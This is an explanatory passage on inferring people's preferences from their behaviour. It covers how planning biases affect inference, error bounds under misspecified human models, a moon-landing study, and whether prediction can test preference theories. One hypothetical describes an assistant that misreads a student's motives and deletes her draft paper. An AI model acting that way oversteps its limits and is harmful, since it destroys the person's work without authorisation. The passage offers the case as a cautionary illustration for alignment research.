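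In one simulation, a driver approached other cars and an observer tried to work out which of four levels of concern for speed the driver had, treating all four as equally likely at first. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much speed mattered, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged if speed mattered little, but swerved off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot.

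| Steps the driver planned ahead | Typical probability the observer gave to the truth |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

The last figure is no better than guessing. The three-step figure is about what we would expect if two of the four possibilities led to overtaking and the other two to merging, since seeing either action would then leave two possibilities. The short-sighted driver drives worse, but their behaviour reveals more about what they want.

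In small random worlds, nearly every bias that Chan and colleagues tried could make behaviour more informative about preferences than perfect planning, given the right strength and enough data. The benefit depended on knowing the bias, and an observer who treated a biased agent as merely Boltzmann-rational could end up with inferences worse than its initial guesses. For example, a short-sighted walker may take a small reward because a larger one is too far ahead to notice, and the observer then concludes that the larger one can't be worth much more.

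Knowing the type of bias but not its strength often gave the observer better results than assuming Boltzmann-rational choice. Even treating one form of short-sightedness as another gave better results than that assumption.

### How accurate the model of errors must be

Even given these results, a small mistake about a person's errors can lead to a large mistake about their preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for actions that can vary continuously, like pressure on a pedal. For any actions an observer has seen, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose true reward is very far from the one the observer infers.

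Suppose an observer sees someone press the pedal all the way down and infers that they want to go fast. In fact, the person wants to go slowly but has a strong bias towards that one pressure. Because the bias affects only a tiny range of pressures, the person's behaviour as a whole is very close to what the observer expects.

Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, and prove a more encouraging result for smoother behaviour. If θ is the true value of the unknown reward and θ′ is the observer's estimate, then

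average of (θ − θ′)² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from those the observer assumes, and is zero if they are the same. The number c measures how sharply the evidence from each action points towards particular values of θ. If D is 0.01 and c is 1, the average squared error is at most 0.02, so the typical error is at most about 0.14. If c is only 0.01, the limit on the squared error is 2, which is no help when θ must lie between 0 and 1.

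The result requires that evidence for θ always curves towards a single peak. This fails if, for example, going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, because the same move is then evidence for two separate ranges. The proof also assumes that only one value of θ fits the data best, so it doesn't address the problem that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The result limits the size of the error but not its effect on the ranking. If two snacks are almost equally valuable to someone, a small error can still put the wrong one first.

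Simulations of grids and a moon-landing game agreed with this second result. Hong and colleagues then collected landing attempts from 10 people and trained a program to imitate their combined behaviour. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of where the players wanted to land improved steadily as its model of them changed from near-perfect play to this imitation. A user study in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* found that overestimating people's rationality can badly distort the inferred rewards.

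These results are encouraging for narrow tasks. In the moon-landing game, however, the researchers knew where the players were meant to land, so they could measure the observer's error. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what people want from a career or a city, so an improvement in the observer's model would be harder to recognise.

### What prediction can test

If two accounts of a person's preferences agree about everything the person would ever do, no choice could show that one of them was wrong. Someone who thinks prediction in new situations is the only test of a preference could therefore say there is nothing left to disagree about.

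New situations do expose many bad accounts of a person's preferences. The theory that a worker wants whatever he chooses can't predict what he will take from an unfamiliar tray until somebody has watched him choose. The theory that he prefers fruit but gives in to temptation predicts that he will take fruit more often if the chocolate is out of sight. This makes the second theory more useful to an observer with limited data.

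Shah and colleagues give an example in which the choice of theory affects how an assistant would help someone. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline despite working long nights. If she underestimated the work, an assistant could help by telling her to start sooner. An observer who attributes the long nights to a love of short-term pleasures might decide that she enjoys them, and delete her draft so that she can rewrite it. Both theories could predict how she will handle her next deadline.

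Requiring a theory to make good predictions in new situations works well here. The two theories would probably predict different reactions to losing the draft, so prediction can still count against the second. If she got angry, a defender of that theory could call her anger another mistake, but would soon need a separate excuse for everything she did.

Prediction is a less useful test of theories about someone's preferences when both theories are reasonable. Observers who disagree about whether a worker's impatience is an error can predict the same choices from every tray of snacks and still disagree about whether to bring him an apple or a Mars bar. If there is no fact about which observer is right, better predictions can't settle the disagreement, and whoever brings the snack needs some other reason for choosing.

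An observer can check whether the aims attributed to someone still predict that person's choices when their thinking improves. Shah and colleagues' grids suggest that this test is more useful than measuring how well an account predicts overall. If we show the chess player the mate she overlooked and she plays it, that is good evidence that she wanted to win. But the test assumes that showing her the mate corrected her thinking without changing her aims.
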